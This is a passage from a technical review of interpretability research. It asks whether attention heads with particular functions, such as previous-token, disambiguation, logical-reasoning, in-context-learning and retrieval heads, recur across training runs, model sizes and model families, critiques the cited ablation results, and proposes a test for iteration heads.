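The first token of each prompt causes a similar problem, because it always attends to itself, so any two heads agree on it. Two heads that attended to one token at a time and agreed nowhere else would score 0.2 on five tokens and 0.02 on 50. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The researchers attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the fall may come from the formula. A simple check would be to leave out the first token, rescale the remaining weights, and compare each head's best match with its average match.

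Even a perfect match in attention shows only that two heads read from the same places. They could still copy different information from there.

### Random starts and model sizes

Pythia's developers released nine extra versions of some of its models, each trained from a different random start. Trott used them to study heads that attend to the previous token, in models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In almost every case, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Its growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

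In the 14M model, which has six layers, the strongest of these heads was in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, counting from 1. Trott concludes that the heads form at consistent times but not in consistent places. He measured only their attention, so the study doesn't show whether they have the same effect on the models' predictions.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a more specific task: working out the meaning of an ambiguous word. "Lamb" means something different in "the marinated lamb" and "the friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the word in two sentences and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the 14M model and 52% for the 410M model. They then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to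 the word that settles its meaning, and that attended more strongly as the model improved.

The 14M model had two such heads, both in layer 3. When the phrase was changed to "the friendly sort of lamb", one attended to "of" instead, so it was mostly a previous-token head. The other still attended to "friendly". But when a verb determined the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", different heads attended to the verb. The 410M model had several heads that handled both changes.

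Disabling the heads had a much larger effect in the small model. The researchers set each head's query and key matrices to zero, so that it could no longer choose where to attend:

| | 14M | 410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads in the model | 24 | 384 |
| Explained variation lost, compared with disabling other heads | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Layers used for this estimate | best layer | average of all layers |

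The effect is about 30 times larger in the small model, where each head is also a much larger share of the model. In the best layer of the 410M model, disabling these heads did no more harm than disabling other heads. Judged by attention, the larger model therefore has heads that look more like general "disambiguation heads", but judged by ablation, it depends on each of them less, perhaps because other heads do overlapping work.

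Across the nine versions of the 14M model, the head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. In the original phrases, the deciding word comes directly before the ambiguous one, so the two studies may well have found some of the same heads, and this finding isn't independent support for Trott's result.

### Different families

#### Propositional logic

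Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models questions like "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". They sorted the important heads into three roles:

- Splitting heads attend to the commas that separate clauses.
- Transmission heads gather information within a clause and move it to the clause's last token.
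- Fact-retrieval heads attend back to the words "True" and "False".

All four models had heads in every role, but the method makes this likely. It scores each important head for the three roles and assigns it the role with the highest score, so each one gets a role even if none fits well.

Ablation is a better test. The table shows accuracy after the researchers replaced the outputs of the top 8 or 64 heads for a role with their averages.

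| Model | Intact | Without 8 transmission heads | Without 64 | Without 8 splitting heads | Without 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.6% | 80.4% | 62.6% | 84.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.8% | 76.8% | 57.4% | 90.4% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 45.2% | 41.2% | 47.0% | 41.2% |

In the Qwen3 models, the roles are clearly distinct. Removing transmission heads does more harm than removing splitting heads, and the harm grows with the number of heads removed. Removing a moderate number of heads from outside the three roles makes little difference.

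Llama scores 55.2% whichever group of heads the researchers remove. This suggests that the damaged model gives the same answer to every question, and that this answer is right 55.2% of the time. Since the intact model scored only five points higher, the test could barely distinguish the heads' roles.

Mistral performs well enough at first for a large drop to be possible, but it also does badly when the researchers remove heads outside the three roles. Its drop therefore doesn't show that the chosen heads matter more than others. The two models fail the test for different reasons, and neither failure shows that the roles are missing.

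The test questions may not be comparable either. Mistral answered 65.1% of the full dataset correctly but 99.4% of the test questions, while Llama scored 63.9% and 60.2%. The researchers may have chosen questions that Mistral could already answer, but not done the same for Llama.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on a pattern across whole layers. In all four models, facts mattered mostly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. The order stayed the same when they put the facts after the expression. For this analysis, they used only pairs of questions with opposite answers where the model got both right. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B got both right in 75% of pairs, Llama in 38% and Mistral in 35%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so the Llama and Mistral results may include many lucky guesses.

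#### Learning from examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give stronger evidence that different heads can carry out the same procedure. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that label sentences with made-up words, for example "foo" for good experiences and "bar" for bad ones. The model has to label a new sentence. They describe three main steps:

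1. "Writer" heads in the middle layers record each example's class at the position of its label.
2. "Reader" heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the matching label.
3. "Brake" heads push against the label that appeared most recently, which would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

The researchers decided in advance what would count as finding a step in another model. The same intervention had to change the answer in the same direction, the 95% interval had to exclude zero, and a matched control had to have no clear effect. The size of the effect was allowed to differ, and it differed by a factor of up to three.

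They tested the reader heads by changing the class of one example's sentence and copying the outputs of 20 reader heads from that run into the original run. This reproduced 60% of the change in Qwen's preference for the right label and 45% in Llama's. In SmolLM3 it reproduced slightly more than the whole change, which is possible if other parts of the model counteract the reader heads.

The readers are in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen's 36 and layers 14 to 27 of Llama's 28, so their relative depth is only roughly similar. In Qwen and SmolLM3, later heads and MLPs pass on much of what the readers write, but in Llama, holding those later parts fixed didn't reduce the readers' effect.

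Comparing models head by head can miss a function they share, as the brake heads show. Several brakes stand out in Qwen, but when Gao and Gao removed 288 of Llama's heads one at a time, no removal changed the model's preference for the right label by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. Removing the 24 best candidates together raised that preference by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

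The evidence was weaker for one link, in which early heads that detect repeated labels help to switch on the readers. Removing these early heads changed the internal switching signal as expected in all three models, but changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen. Gao and Gao suggest that the heads also carry other information in the other two models.

They also separate what the architecture requires from what training determines, which helps predict which findings should transfer to other models. For example, the readers still have to attend to something when no label matches, so any model that uses this procedure will need a sink. Training determines how many readers there are and which layers they are in.

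#### Other jobs

Retrieval looks similar across model families. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used eight tasks that involve finding facts in companies' annual reports. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked retrieval heads separately for each task, removed the top heads for one task and tested the model on all eight. Because the tasks are the same in each model, the models can be compared without matching their heads.

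Heads chosen for one task usually mattered for the others too. But the models were more alike in which tasks were fragile than in which task's heads did the most damage. Task fragility in one model explained 18–59% of the variation in another, while the damage done by each task's heads explained only 2–15%. With only eight tasks, both ranges are imprecise, and the shared fragility may partly reflect that some tasks are harder for any damaged model.

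According to Chen and colleagues, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the heads that perform a function can change during training and with model size, while the overall algorithm stays the same. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites evidence that several large language models have successor heads, which map a number or weekday to the next one.

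### What this means for iteration heads

Cabannes and colleagues demonstrated transfer from the polynomial rule to parity within one small model. The model kept its weights when the task changed, so it could reuse the head it already had. This result does not show whether a second model has a corresponding head.

Their other experiments partly answer the question, because many separately trained models formed the circuit, although some trained on parity didn't. That supports the weakest claim for tiny models of one design trained on a few similar tasks. The experiments can't test the stronger claims. Most of the models had only one head in each of two layers, so any two models with the circuit had to have it in the same places. In the model with three layers and two heads per layer, the circuit was spread over several heads.

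A test of the stronger claims needs models in which the head could be in many places:

1. Train 50 refits of a model with, say, six layers and eight heads per layer on the polynomial rule.
2. In each refit, use half the test inputs to find the head that most often attends to the next input.
3. On the other half, block that attention and check whether the next written state is wrong. As a control, do the same to other heads in the layer.
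4. Record the layer and number of each head that passes.

If most refits have such a head, the function is reproducible in this design. If the heads also cluster at one depth, the second claim holds too. The heads' index numbers should be random, so a strong pattern in them would suggest a flaw in the experiment. If no single head passes, the researchers should block groups of heads before concluding that the circuit is missing, because Llama's braking heads were visible only as a group.

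Researchers could run the same test on pretrained models, using the running totals of repeated numbers suggested in the previous section. They could start with a base model and its chat version, where the head with the same number should pass, and then test models from other families, where heads might share only their function. The rule Gao and Gao used for their own circuit would be a reasonable standard for success.

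Researchers could test more than where the head attends by copying its four matrices between a base model and its chat version and checking whether it still retrieves the right input. To do this between separate training runs of the same model, they would first have to translate one model's residual stream into the other's, because the two can represent the same information in different directions.
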